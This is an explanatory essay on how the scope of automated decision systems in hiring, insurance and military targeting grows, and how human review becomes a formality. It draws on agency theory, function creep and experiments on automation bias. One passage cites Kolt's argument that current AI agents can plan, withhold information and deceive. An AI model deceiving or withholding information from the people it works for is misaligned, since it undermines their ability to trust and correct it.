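# Scope creep in automated decision systems: hiring, insurance and military targeting

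## Delegated authority and its scope

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or an object, or that produces a score or recommendation on which somebody rests a decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, insurers to set prices and handle claims, and armed forces to find possible targets in sensor data. Most of these systems start with a narrow job. Scope creep is the growth of that job past its original limits without an open decision that weighs the whole change. (Function creep, an older academic term, covers the gradual change of a data system's function.)

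Showing that a power has grown requires knowing who first held it, who received it and what its limits were. Economists and lawyers developed most of the vocabulary for this with human managers, brokers and employees in mind, and only some of it fits software well.

### Principals, agents and software

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave economists their standard definition of an agency relationship, in which a principal engages an agent to perform some service on the principal's behalf and hands over part of the power to decide. The power handed over is delegated authority. An employer delegates authority by letting a recruiter choose whom to interview, and a general does so by letting a subordinate approve certain strikes.

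Delegation creates costs because agents have their own interests. Jensen and Meckling divide these costs into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and a "residual loss", the harm from decisions that still differ from those that would have served the principal best.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the loss persists when the agent is a program, which gains nothing from leisure or promotion. One cause is a specification gap. Nobody can write down an objective completely, and the software follows the written version. A system told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Another cause is an information gap, since the software may act on material that the principal never sees and would have rejected. The specification gap also arises in hiring, where an employer wants people who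 will do the job well, cannot express that in a form a computer can use, and settles for resemblance to people it hired before.

Lawyers use the word "agent" more strictly. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that at common law a computer program cannot be an agent, because it is not a person who can hold rights and owe duties. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own ends, outside the scope of his employment. Because a program is an instrument, its user has no such defense when it malfunctions, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction.

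Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects to the view that software merely follows its programming. He argues that current AI agents can plan, withhold information and deceive, so the duties that agency law imposes on human agents, including honesty, have become relevant to software. This is a fair point about agents that carry out open-ended instructions. It applies less to a program that scores insurance claims, and it does not change DeMott's answer about who is liable. The economic sense of "agent" is more useful for tracing how powers grow, provided one remembers that the supplier is usually an agent too, with interests of its own.

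### Formal and real authority

Suppose software has ranked 400 applications for one post. If the recruiter looks at the first ten names, sees nothing wrong and signs off the list, it is unclear whether she or the software made the decision.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The recruiter had the formal authority to reject the list, but she had little real authority because she did not know enough about the 400 applicants to prefer a different order.

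Their model makes this exact. A principal learns enough to judge the options for herself with probability E, and an agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite and gains B. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite, which is worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their preferences agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected gain, after subtracting the cost g(E) of informing herself, is

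E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term represents rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal who is neither lazy nor deceived still accepts the recommendation, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing and a choice of her own might turn out worse. Suppose the recruiter is properly informed in one case out of ten and the software in nine out of ten. The software then has real authority in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of cases. With E and e fixed, that share does not depend on α, so a poor match between the ranking and the employer's needs makes rubber-stamping more harmful to the employer but no less frequent.

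In the same formula, the recruiter's gain from a little more checking is (1 − αe)·B, which shrinks as the software becomes informed more often. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.6B to 0.28B. Better software therefore gives her good reason to check less, and real authority moves further towards the machine although nobody has changed her job description. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions with the same effect, including an overloaded superior and a decision too urgent for a thorough investigation, both of which are common where people supervise software.

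The model was built for humans and fits software less well in two ways. Its main argument for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him, but this does not apply to a program. In the model, the principal also knows α. A recruiter using purchased software rarely does, so she may keep signing lists because she believes α is 0.8 when it is 0.3.

Some of the real authority may lie with the software's vendor rather than its user. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole to commercial language models that advise managers. The vendor fixes the model's values in training, the organisation writes prompts and designs workflows, and the individual user asks the questions. Neither the organisation nor the user can undo what the vendor did. Park calls this "stacked delegation". To test the idea, he gave several models 20 business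 decisions, each with two options. One was an open model, tested in versions from before and after its vendor trained it in values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The decisions were hypothetical, and language models differ from claims-scoring programs, but a buyer who cannot inspect or retrain a scoring program is in much the same position.

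A human signature can still have value. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a workable test: approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Approval is nominal if that person lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse.

### Five bounds on a delegation

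The scope of a delegation is the set of limits on it. Five limits cover most of what matters in hiring, insurance and military targeting: the system's purpose, the people it covers, the inputs it may use, the consequences it can impose, and the human review it requires. In targeting, the limit on who is covered must also specify which objects are, such as vehicles and buildings.

A system's scope can expand on one of these five bounds while the other four stay the same. The table shows this for a hypothetical program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, changing one bound at a time.

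| Bound | As first agreed | Growth on this bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the applicants best suited to the work | Find suitable applicants likely to accept low pay |
| People covered | Applicants for warehouse jobs | Applicants for office jobs as well |
| Inputs | Application form and CV | Public social-media posts as well |
| Consequences | A low rank means a later reading | A low rank also bars a new application for a year |
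| Human review | A recruiter opens every application before approving | The recruiter approves in batches without opening them |

The scope creep in the last row involves no change to the code, data or contract, so an auditor who examined only the program would not detect it. In practice, the bounds often change together. For example, an employer that uses its applicant scores to choose staff for redundancy changes the purpose, the people and the consequences all at once.

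Engineers tend to describe scope differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* equates it with an AI agent's rights to reach data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. A technician can switch off these permissions but can't switch off a single purpose, because the same permissions serve many purposes. Kolt cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that trustees and others who hold power on someone's behalf could use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Limits on purpose therefore depend mostly on contracts, policies and statutes, and on someone checking that they are followed.

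It also depends on someone having stated the purpose clearly, which principals often do not do. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open the choice of platform, customers and methods. Principals sometimes leave such gaps on purpose because they expect the agent to know better when it acts. The law fills these gaps for human agents by requiring them to interpret instructions reasonably. An employer that installs a ranking tool "to support recruitment" has left the same kind of gap, and later disputes over whether the tool has exceeded its purpose will depend on what those words covered.

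Human review differs somewhat from the other four bounds. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), who study supply chains, distinguish authority (which decisions a system may make) from autonomy (how independently it carries them out). A program that loses its human checker gains autonomy but no authority under their definitions. The distinction is sound, but anyone tracking the growth of a delegation needs to consider both, because a rejected applicant loses a safeguard when human review is removed, even if the program's authority hasn't grown.

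### Stages and levels of automation

Automation is a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work behind a decision into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They can also divide the work badly between people and machines, since automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing some of it.

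Degrees of delegated authority are easiest to see in how an action is chosen. At the lowest level, a program lists the options and a person does the rest. At a higher level, it proposes one option and waits for approval. Above that, it acts unless someone objects within a set time, and at the highest level, it acts without waiting for approval or objections.

The warehouse program might collect and score every application by itself, which would heavily automate the first two functions. The recruiter then chooses whom to interview and whom to reject, and a clerk sends the letters. If the employer later sets a cut-off score, the software takes over the recruiter's choice. If the software also emails rejections as soon as it has scored the applications, it takes over the last function too.

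Decision support is the usual name for software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. In the four-function scheme, it stops short of the last two functions or at most proposes a choice. But the argument about real authority suggests that whoever analyses the information and draws up the options may settle the outcome before the formal choice begins. For a related reason, Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, refuse to treat "fully automated" decisions as the only ones that matter. They point out that a program that calculates risk scores for criminal courts is only partly automated, yet may deserve more scrutiny than the fully automatic translation of company news.

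### Where software enters in hiring, insurance and targeting

In employment, the original power belongs to the employer, which decides whom to hire, what to pay and whom to dismiss, within the limits of labour and discrimination law. The employer normally delegates that power to managers and personnel staff before any software is involved. Hiring runs from advertisement and application through screening, tests and interviews to an offer, and further decisions follow on schedules, appraisals, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Software usually enters at screening, where one vacancy can bring in more applications than anyone has time to read. It is also used after hiring. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that ride-hailing and logistics firms already use software to allocate tasks and set performance measures, which managers used to do. Such performance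 records can later become grounds for dismissal.

Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who screens applicants using a program that rates them. Nobody has trained her properly in its limits, her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, and she has no time to assess candidates independently. She formally makes the decision, but her managers and the program's designers have shaped most of it.

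An insurer's power narrows once it has sold a policy. Before the sale, it decides whether to offer cover and sets the price and other terms, subject to regulation. Afterwards, it owes what the policy promises and can only judge whether a given loss or treatment is covered. Health insurers often make part of this judgement early, through prior authorization, the requirement that they approve a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. Then come the claim itself, fraud checks, a valuation, payment or refusal, and possibly an appeal. Underwriters, claims handlers and medical reviewers exercise these powers for the company. Insurers have long used statistical formulas to set prices, so software was easy to introduce into pricing. In claims, software usually starts by sorting files into those that staff can pay quickly and those that need a closer look.

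In military targeting, the power to use force belongs to the state and passes down a chain of command to a commander with authority to approve a strike. The sequence begins when a sensor detects something, which is then identified and tracked. Someone then nominates a target by proposing a person or object for attack. Staff assess the legality of the strike and the likely harm to civilians, the commander approves or refuses it, and a crew or a weapon carries out an approved attack. Software is usually introduced at detection and identification, where drones and satellites produce more imagery than analysts can watch, and its use can easily extend to nomination. Some defensive weapons, built to stop incoming missiles within seconds, run the whole sequence, including firing, once an operator has switched them to automatic.

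Mistakes in these settings differ in how reversible they are. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features that should govern any delegation, and want tighter control over tasks with irreversible effects. An employer can reopen a rejected application, at least until someone else has the job, but a commander cannot undo a strike. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim late, though late payment makes up for damage to a car better than for a missed course of treatment.

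## What counts as scope creep

Employers, insurers and armies change their software all the time, often for good reasons, so growth alone is not scope creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) is the fullest attempt to explain what counts as creep, though it uses the older term "function creep". According to Koops, hundreds of publications a year use that term to criticise technology, but no earlier paper was about the concept itself.

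### Koops's definition

Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system. In an example from Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a company installs a system to control which workers may enter its grounds and later uses it to track attendance.

The system's "proper activity" is what it is for, which is narrower than what it can do. *Function creep*, a course page on digital ethics, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. The entry system is for keeping out people who have no business on the site. But what counts as "proper" is a judgement, and the definition doesn't specify whose. The employer may think knowing who is at work was always part of controlling the gate.

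"Transformative" means that the system now does a different kind of thing. Adding a second gate would not be transformative, but keeping attendance records is, because a manager can dock pay over them. Outside the workplace, the same course page describes police DNA databases in Britain and Norway, whose purposes were widened in the name of security. It says this ended up challenging the presumption of innocence and revealing family ties that people had not known about.

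A change can happen "imperceptibly" without being secret. The workers pass the gate every day and may even have had a memo about attendance, but people miss that the change is one of kind. Koops uses this to tell function creep from innovation. In function creep, the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative", so the discussion it needed never takes place. That makes the change "therewith contestable". A worker who finds attendance records reasonable can still object that the company introduced them without that discussion.

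Other definitions are looser. *Function creep and privacy*, from the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, applies the term whenever someone adds new functions to a system intended for other purposes, or links the system to data held for another function. Under this definition, even a fully debated extension is creep, so the term no longer distinguishes deliberate changes from those that people drifted into.

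Koops also examines how people use the word "creep", which suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, and which nobody uses as praise. Drawing on argumentation theory, he holds that someone who calls a change creep is claiming that what looks like steady extension contains a jump, and is demanding a debate about that jump. The employer, describing the same attendance records, will talk of innovation or of making better use of data it already has. Calling the change creep therefore starts a debate but doesn't settle it, because the critic still has to show where the jump is.

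Koops places the term close to slippery-slope arguments, which need a different kind of proof. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes someone who accepts measure A but fears that it will lead other people to support measure B. That person has to forecast B, whereas someone who alleges scope creep is usually claiming that B has already happened and needs records to show it.

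### Neighbouring terms

Several other things look like scope creep. Feature creep is the piling up of functions in a product. A payroll program that acquires a calendar and a chat window has plenty of it, but has no more authority over anyone than before. (Project managers use "scope creep" itself for a project whose task list outgrows its budget, a sense that has no role here.)

Misuse occurs when a person breaks a system's rules but the system's scope stays the same. A claims handler who runs her neighbour's name through a fraud program exceeds her own permission, but the insurer has not given the software a wider role. If her managers find out and let such searches become routine, the misuse becomes scope creep, because the program now covers people it was never meant to cover.

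Automation bias is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can be fully present on the first day someone uses the software, before the software's role has had time to expand.

Two terms from the study of accidents come closer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" for the way NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, before the loss of Challenger in 1986. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Chicago Press, that after each instance engineers "redefined" the departure from predicted performance as "an acceptable risk". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) used her term to explain the loss of a second shuttle. Foam had come off one part of the fuel tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

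Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how reasonable this felt to people inside NASA. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again, and others became so frequent that they seemed normal. Nobody hid the problems, and staff believed that by following all the rules they had done everything possible for safety. Before each launch, NASA held a formal, adversarial four-tier review that was open to all. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, and they approved the decision to fly each time.

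At NASA, the standard for acceptable damage shifted, but the managers had always had the power to launch. An insurer that gets used to a rising error rate in its claims software has also normalised a deviance without giving the software any new power. Scope creep and normalised deviance overlap when people get used to a breach of one of the bounds, such as refusals going out unread. Vaughan's account is also a warning to anyone investigating creep that a file can be full of proper approvals even if nobody looked at the whole.

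The second term, practical drift, is Scott Snook's. It means the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures", as quoted in ISHN's *practical drift and writing safety rules*. Snook used it to explain how two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe some of the gaps between written procedures and practice in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew one route so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency, and the operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure.

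Neither departure gave the helicopter crews any more authority, so this was drift without scope creep. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) describes similar drift among clinicians, whose workarounds for awkward software become normal and gradually wear away safeguards without the organisation noticing. When the safeguard is a person's check on the machine, practical drift is one way scope creep happens.

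### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz disputes the assumption, made so far in this section, that a system has a settled purpose to depart from. He argues that face recognition and other algorithmic systems are "built to be repurposed", and that the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. On this view, creep is how these systems normally operate, and treating it as an exception flatters the people in charge by suggesting that they are usually in control. Mark Andrejevic comes close to this view in his book *Infoglut*. In a passage reproduced in Carrigan's *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015), Andrejevic cites an analyst's remark that the tools for judging credit risk and detecting fraud are also used to fight terrorism, and calls function creep "all but irresistible".

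Kornweitz's main case is the World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis firm with ties to American intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying information to the United States. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The system was doing nothing new, and the danger came from a use of the data that people could imagine.

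The danger was real, but it is a poor example of scope creep because nobody had gained any new power to decide. It shows that a definition based on what a system does will miss some of the harm the system causes, which is a different complaint. Kornweitz is right that the technology can do almost anything, but whoever delegates a task still sets the limits. A spreadsheet can calculate anything too, yet the clerk who uses it may have authority only to pay invoices under £500. Flexible software makes such limits easier to cross but does not remove them.

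According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes that those responsible regularly assess how the system is working and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has occurred, they must explain why they think the change fits the system's purpose and, where needed, take measures to make it more acceptable. Kornweitz considers this part of a "standard view" that assumes benevolent operators with full control. That seems unfair, because the assessments would hardly need to be regular if creep were rare, and the remedy would work just as well if every system crept.

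The weakness of this test is that whoever benefits from a new use may also be the one judging it. An employer that profits from its attendance records will decide that they fit the gate's purpose. The course page on function creep recommends evaluation by an independent party where possible, and a risk assessment for each new function as thorough as the one for the original system. These measures partly address the problem, but not Kornweitz's deeper worry that powerful interests decide what counts as the correct use in the first place.

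### When the stated purpose stays the same

A regular check on a system's purpose can also miss that the system has become much harsher. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) argues that welfare software combines support and control from the start, and that the balance between them can shift while the mandate stays the same. He judges the balance by who bears the loss when the software wrongly flags someone. In a system oriented to support, the state bears it, for instance by helping a person who would have managed alone, while in one oriented to control, the person flagged loses a benefit or receives a penalty.

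Dedyaev traced six state and county systems through 52 documents. His starkest example is MiDAS, Michigan's program for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, which falsely accused about 40,000 people. It is weaker evidence of a shift from support to control than it seems, because the unemployment benefit was meant to support people, while Michigan used MiDAS to catch fraud from the start.

New York is a better example of the argument. Its labour department introduced fraud-detection software for unemployment benefits during the 2020 emergency, then made it permanent. Claimants could still formally appeal, but Dedyaev reports that the appeal board presumed guilt, the department found fraud without having to prove intent, and claimants struggled to reach a live agent. The department also extended the software to a separate fund for excluded workers. Dedyaev classes this extension as function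 creep in Koops's sense of outward growth, but says that Koops's concept does not cover the decay of appeals.

One researcher did all the coding, and systems that ended up in court leave more documents than those that didn't. The movement isn't universal either, since a Los Angeles County program that predicts homelessness showed no shift towards control in four years. Still, the New York case is enough to show that purpose can't be the only thing to check. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) describes the same pattern in surveillance law, where the aim of a power stays largely the same while its safeguards gradually weaken, typically after someone has argued that the safeguards make the power ineffective.

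### A test for scope creep

A system's scope has crept if its present use differs from what the first document authorising it allowed, and nobody entitled to decide has approved the whole difference. The comparison covers all five bounds: purpose, people covered, inputs, consequences and human review.

The first document may be a contract, a board minute, a military directive or a statute. Evidence of present use has to come from practice, because manuals tend to describe how the system was meant to run. Dedyaev's coding rules are a good model. He compares a program's official justification with the decisions it produces, and judges whether human oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that oversight is nominal, since the recommendations may be good. An appeal is human review after a decision, so the decay of appeals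 in New York counts under the fifth bound.

To approve the whole change in a system's scope, a person must see the original and current limits side by side and have authority over every limit that changed. The decision must also be disclosed, at least to whoever oversees that person. A classified military order can meet this last requirement.

This departs from Koops in two ways. Growth counts as creep even if everyone noticed it, as long as nobody decided on it. Losing a safeguard also counts, even if the system's function stays the same. The test has a problem Kornweitz would recognise, which is that whoever drafts the first document sets the baseline. If a vendor gets "workforce decisions" written in as the purpose, almost nothing can count as creep on that bound. The other four bounds may still catch something, but the test only measures whether a system stays within what was delegated,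 so a system can pass even if the delegation was bad.

Three invented cases put some pressure on it.

A car insurer approves a program that flags suspicious claims, on condition that one of two experienced handlers reads each flagged claim before the company refuses it. Both handlers leave, nobody replaces them during a hiring freeze, and a clerk releases the refusals in weekly batches. The software is the same version the insurer approved, but a flag used to lead to a reading and now leads to a refusal, so both the consequences and the human review have changed. The finance director approved the freeze and was entitled to, but that was a decision about salaries. This is scope creep because no one with authority over claims decided that the program should refuse them.

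Scope creep can occur even when every step is authorized. Suppose an army buys software to find vehicles in drone footage so that planners can map traffic. Over three years, one officer adds buildings, another adds phone-location data, a third has the software rank what it finds, and a fourth sends the top-ranked results to the staff who nominate targets. Each officer has the authority to approve that step, but no one ever approves the overall change from mapping traffic to helping choose what the army attacks.

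Even if the fourth officer knew what the system had become, the officer's approval covered all of it only if the officer had the original authorisation to hand and authority over the earlier changes. Otherwise the officer approved one more step from a baseline that had already moved, much as NASA's reviewers did. This test is perhaps stricter than most organisations would like, because approving changes one at a time is often a sensible way to learn. The test allows that, provided someone assesses the combined changes at some point. If a commander with the necessary authority does so and approves the total, the creep ends on that date and the approved scope becomes the new baseline.

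**The legislature votes for the expansion.** A state uses a program to score written tests for clerical jobs in its civil service. After public hearings, the legislature passes a law that extends the program to police recruits, adds their social-media posts to its inputs and lets it reject candidates with no human check. This is by far the largest expansion of the three cases, but it isn't scope creep, because the legislature decided to make it. It may still be unwise, or unlawful on other grounds.

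The Dutch definition, which depends on whether functions were added, would give the opposite answer. Its summary also mentions the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments knowingly accepted a loss of privacy. Under the test, a loss that a legislature has openly weighed is a political choice rather than scope creep. It would be scope creep if the legislature had reached the same result through a dozen small amendments, or through an undebated clause in a budget bill permitting "related uses", because a vote approves only what the members had in front of them.

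## How human review becomes a formality

Human review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. The reviewer keeps her job title and still signs the decisions, but she loses the time, information or freedom she would need to refuse. Five ordinary features of office work cause this: the number of cases, the time allowed for each, the default outcome, the consequences of disagreeing and the targets managers set.

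### How advice turns into a decision

Suppose an employer has ten interview places and receives 1,000 applications. It buys software to rank them, but expects a recruiter to read every application and treat the ranking as a second opinion. At four minutes each, this would take almost 67 hours. The recruiter's manager gives her half a day, or about 13 seconds per application. She sensibly starts at the top of the ranking instead, reads 50 applications properly and picks ten people to interview.

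The other 950 applicants then receive a rejection email, although nobody decided that the software should reject them. The employer had set the system to reject anyone who had not been offered an interview when the vacancy closed, and the recruiter ran out of time after the first 50. If the default had been to hold unread applications until someone opened them, the same ranking would only have delayed those applicants.

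The recruiter rejects 40 of the 990 people who miss out. The ranking and the default exclude the other 950, or 96 per cent. She can reject a weak applicant whom the software ranks too high, because she sees the application, but she never finds out about a strong applicant whom it ranks too low. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 would have impressed her and that the software put 30 of those in the top 50. She has 30 good people for ten places, so the shortlist looks excellent and she has good reason to trust the ranking more next time, even though it left out 70 people she would have liked.

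An auditor could easily miss this. Dedyaev judges human oversight partly by how often reviewers reject a program's recommendations, and this recruiter turned down 40 of the 50 people the software put in front of her. Her 80 per cent rejection rate covers only the applications she opened, even though it looks like vigorous oversight. A better check would be for her to spend another half day reading 50 applications drawn at random from the 950. She could expect to find three or four strong ones, and the chance of finding none would be about 2 per cent.

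*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) traces the same problem through Chinese imperial history. After the An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent, although he kept the right to decide everything. Niu calls this "routing capture" and argues that software which retrieves and ranks documents now plays the same role. The Tang example can't prove anything about recruitment software, but it suggests that the effect depends on the person in charge having too much to read, rather than on advanced technology.

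Disagreeing with the ranking also takes more work and exposes the recruiter to more blame. To interview applicant number 430, she must find the application and then explain to her manager why she went against the ranking, which she never has to do when she follows it. If number 430 turns out badly, the mistake is hers alone, but she can partly blame the software for a bad hire from the top ten. Niu makes a similar point about official paperwork: approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so relying on the draft is rational.

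Niu's extreme example is Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. In a modern office, a reviewer who objects is more likely to get a reputation for being obstructive. That penalty is much milder, but every refusal risks adding to it.

Performance targets can set penalties in advance for careful review or for disagreeing with the software. A target for speed discourages reviewers from reading the file, whatever they would have concluded. A target for agreement is worse because it counts every disagreement as a failure, so even a reviewer with plenty of time and a full file is not free to overrule the software.

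### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine's help. Call the person's action X and the system's classification Y. The person's share of causal responsibility is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

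H(X), the entropy of the action, is the uncertainty about what the person will do, measured in bits. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. The person's share is 0 if the output completely determines the action, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person acts independently of the output.

The recruiter interviews ten of 1,000 applicants, so H(X) is about 0.0808 bits per applicant. She chooses one in five of the top 50, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty for each of them and none for the other 950. The average over all applicants is 0.05 × 0.722, or 0.0361 bits. Dividing that by 0.0808 gives her share, about 45 per cent. If she had invited the ranking's top ten without reading anything, her share would have been zero.

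A score of 45 per cent seems high for someone who opened one application in 20. It is an average over 50 people on whom she exercised judgement and 950 on whom she exercised none, and it would be little comfort to the 950. The measure also ignores the quality of the judgement, so a reviewer who tossed a coin for every applicant would score 1.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality-control inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and had to judge whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which were longer on average. The batches overlapped, so nobody could be sure. A red or green square showed the system's classification. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 69 per cent correctly. The experimenters varied the overlap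 so that, unaided, half the students could match the more accurate system and the rest could match only the less accurate one.

The table compares the share the students took with the share a perfectly rational person would have taken. Its last column gives the pair's sensitivity, a measure of how well they told defective items from intact ones. A less accurate person or system working alone had a sensitivity of 1.0, and an accurate one had a sensitivity of 2.3.

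| Person | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The students contributed less when the system was better, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest. But the less accurate students overrated their own ability and kept 46 per cent of the decision when they should have kept 12. With the accurate system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, below the 2.3 that the system achieved alone, so they would have done better to follow the system every time.

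This complicates the demand for "meaningful human control", a central topic in debates about autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful contribution. Their results also show that a person can contribute a great deal and make the outcome worse.

Review did help in some conditions. When an accurate student worked with an accurate system, the pair reached 2.6, better than either alone, because each had information the other lacked. The less accurate pairs also did slightly better than either partner alone. When one partner was much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better partner.

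A second experiment gave 30 students the harder task and varied how the system weighted different mistakes. One accurate system used the same weighting as the students. The other had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective, so it caught 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. The students' share rose from 43 per cent with the first system to 85 per cent with the second, because they noticed the second system's false alarms and stopped deferring to it.

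That is encouraging for anyone reviewing the output of software whose vendor has different priorities. But the students saw on the screen after every item whether they had been right. The recruiter never learns how the 950 would have performed in the job, so she has no comparable way to discover that the ranking is poor.

### Reviewers given biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested people who received no such feedback. The 528 usable participants, recruited online in the United States, mostly had little or no experience of hiring. They had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview, based on their résumés. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had the wrong qualifications, which let the researchers discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

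Participants first chose candidates without advice, then did three more rounds with recommendations from a simulated AI, which the researchers had skewed by race to varying degrees. Over 1,526 usable rounds, people with no advice or with balanced advice showed no significant preference for either group. For well-paid jobs, they picked mostly White candidates 49 per cent of the time without advice. That rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the bias was moderate, the rate at which participants chose White candidates did not differ significantly from the rate at which the AI recommended them.

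Doubting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still changed their choices substantially under some of the biased advice. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task appeared to make participants choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes about 13 per cent more often. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

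Since the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore shows how people break ties, not whether they would pass over a clearly better candidate on a program's recommendation. Still, a large pool of applications contains many near-ties, and an employer that breaks them by race is discriminating. A reviewer may also have trouble noticing the bias. Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, and a single shortlist that favors two White candidates could be innocent. The bias is visible only across many shortlists, and someone approving them one at a time doesn't see the overall pattern.

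Professionals did no better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

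About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that considered both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

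Money may explain part of this. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did well, and in the hiring task the generic model was right about 91 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the fair one. Anyone who overrode the generic model for fairness could therefore expect to earn a little less. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which suggests that a formal right to disagree does little for people who don't know when their employer wants them to use it.

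The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because reviewers overrode it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports that warning, but it used small payments and invented vacancies, so it can't show how often this happens in real offices. It also suggests that removing gender from the model before anyone used it worked better than asking a person to catch the bias afterwards.

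### Why requiring a human may not help

European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expect institutions to comply by adding people to automated processes. They also expect those people to base their decisions largely on the system's output. The institution would then satisfy the rule, but little would change for the person affected.

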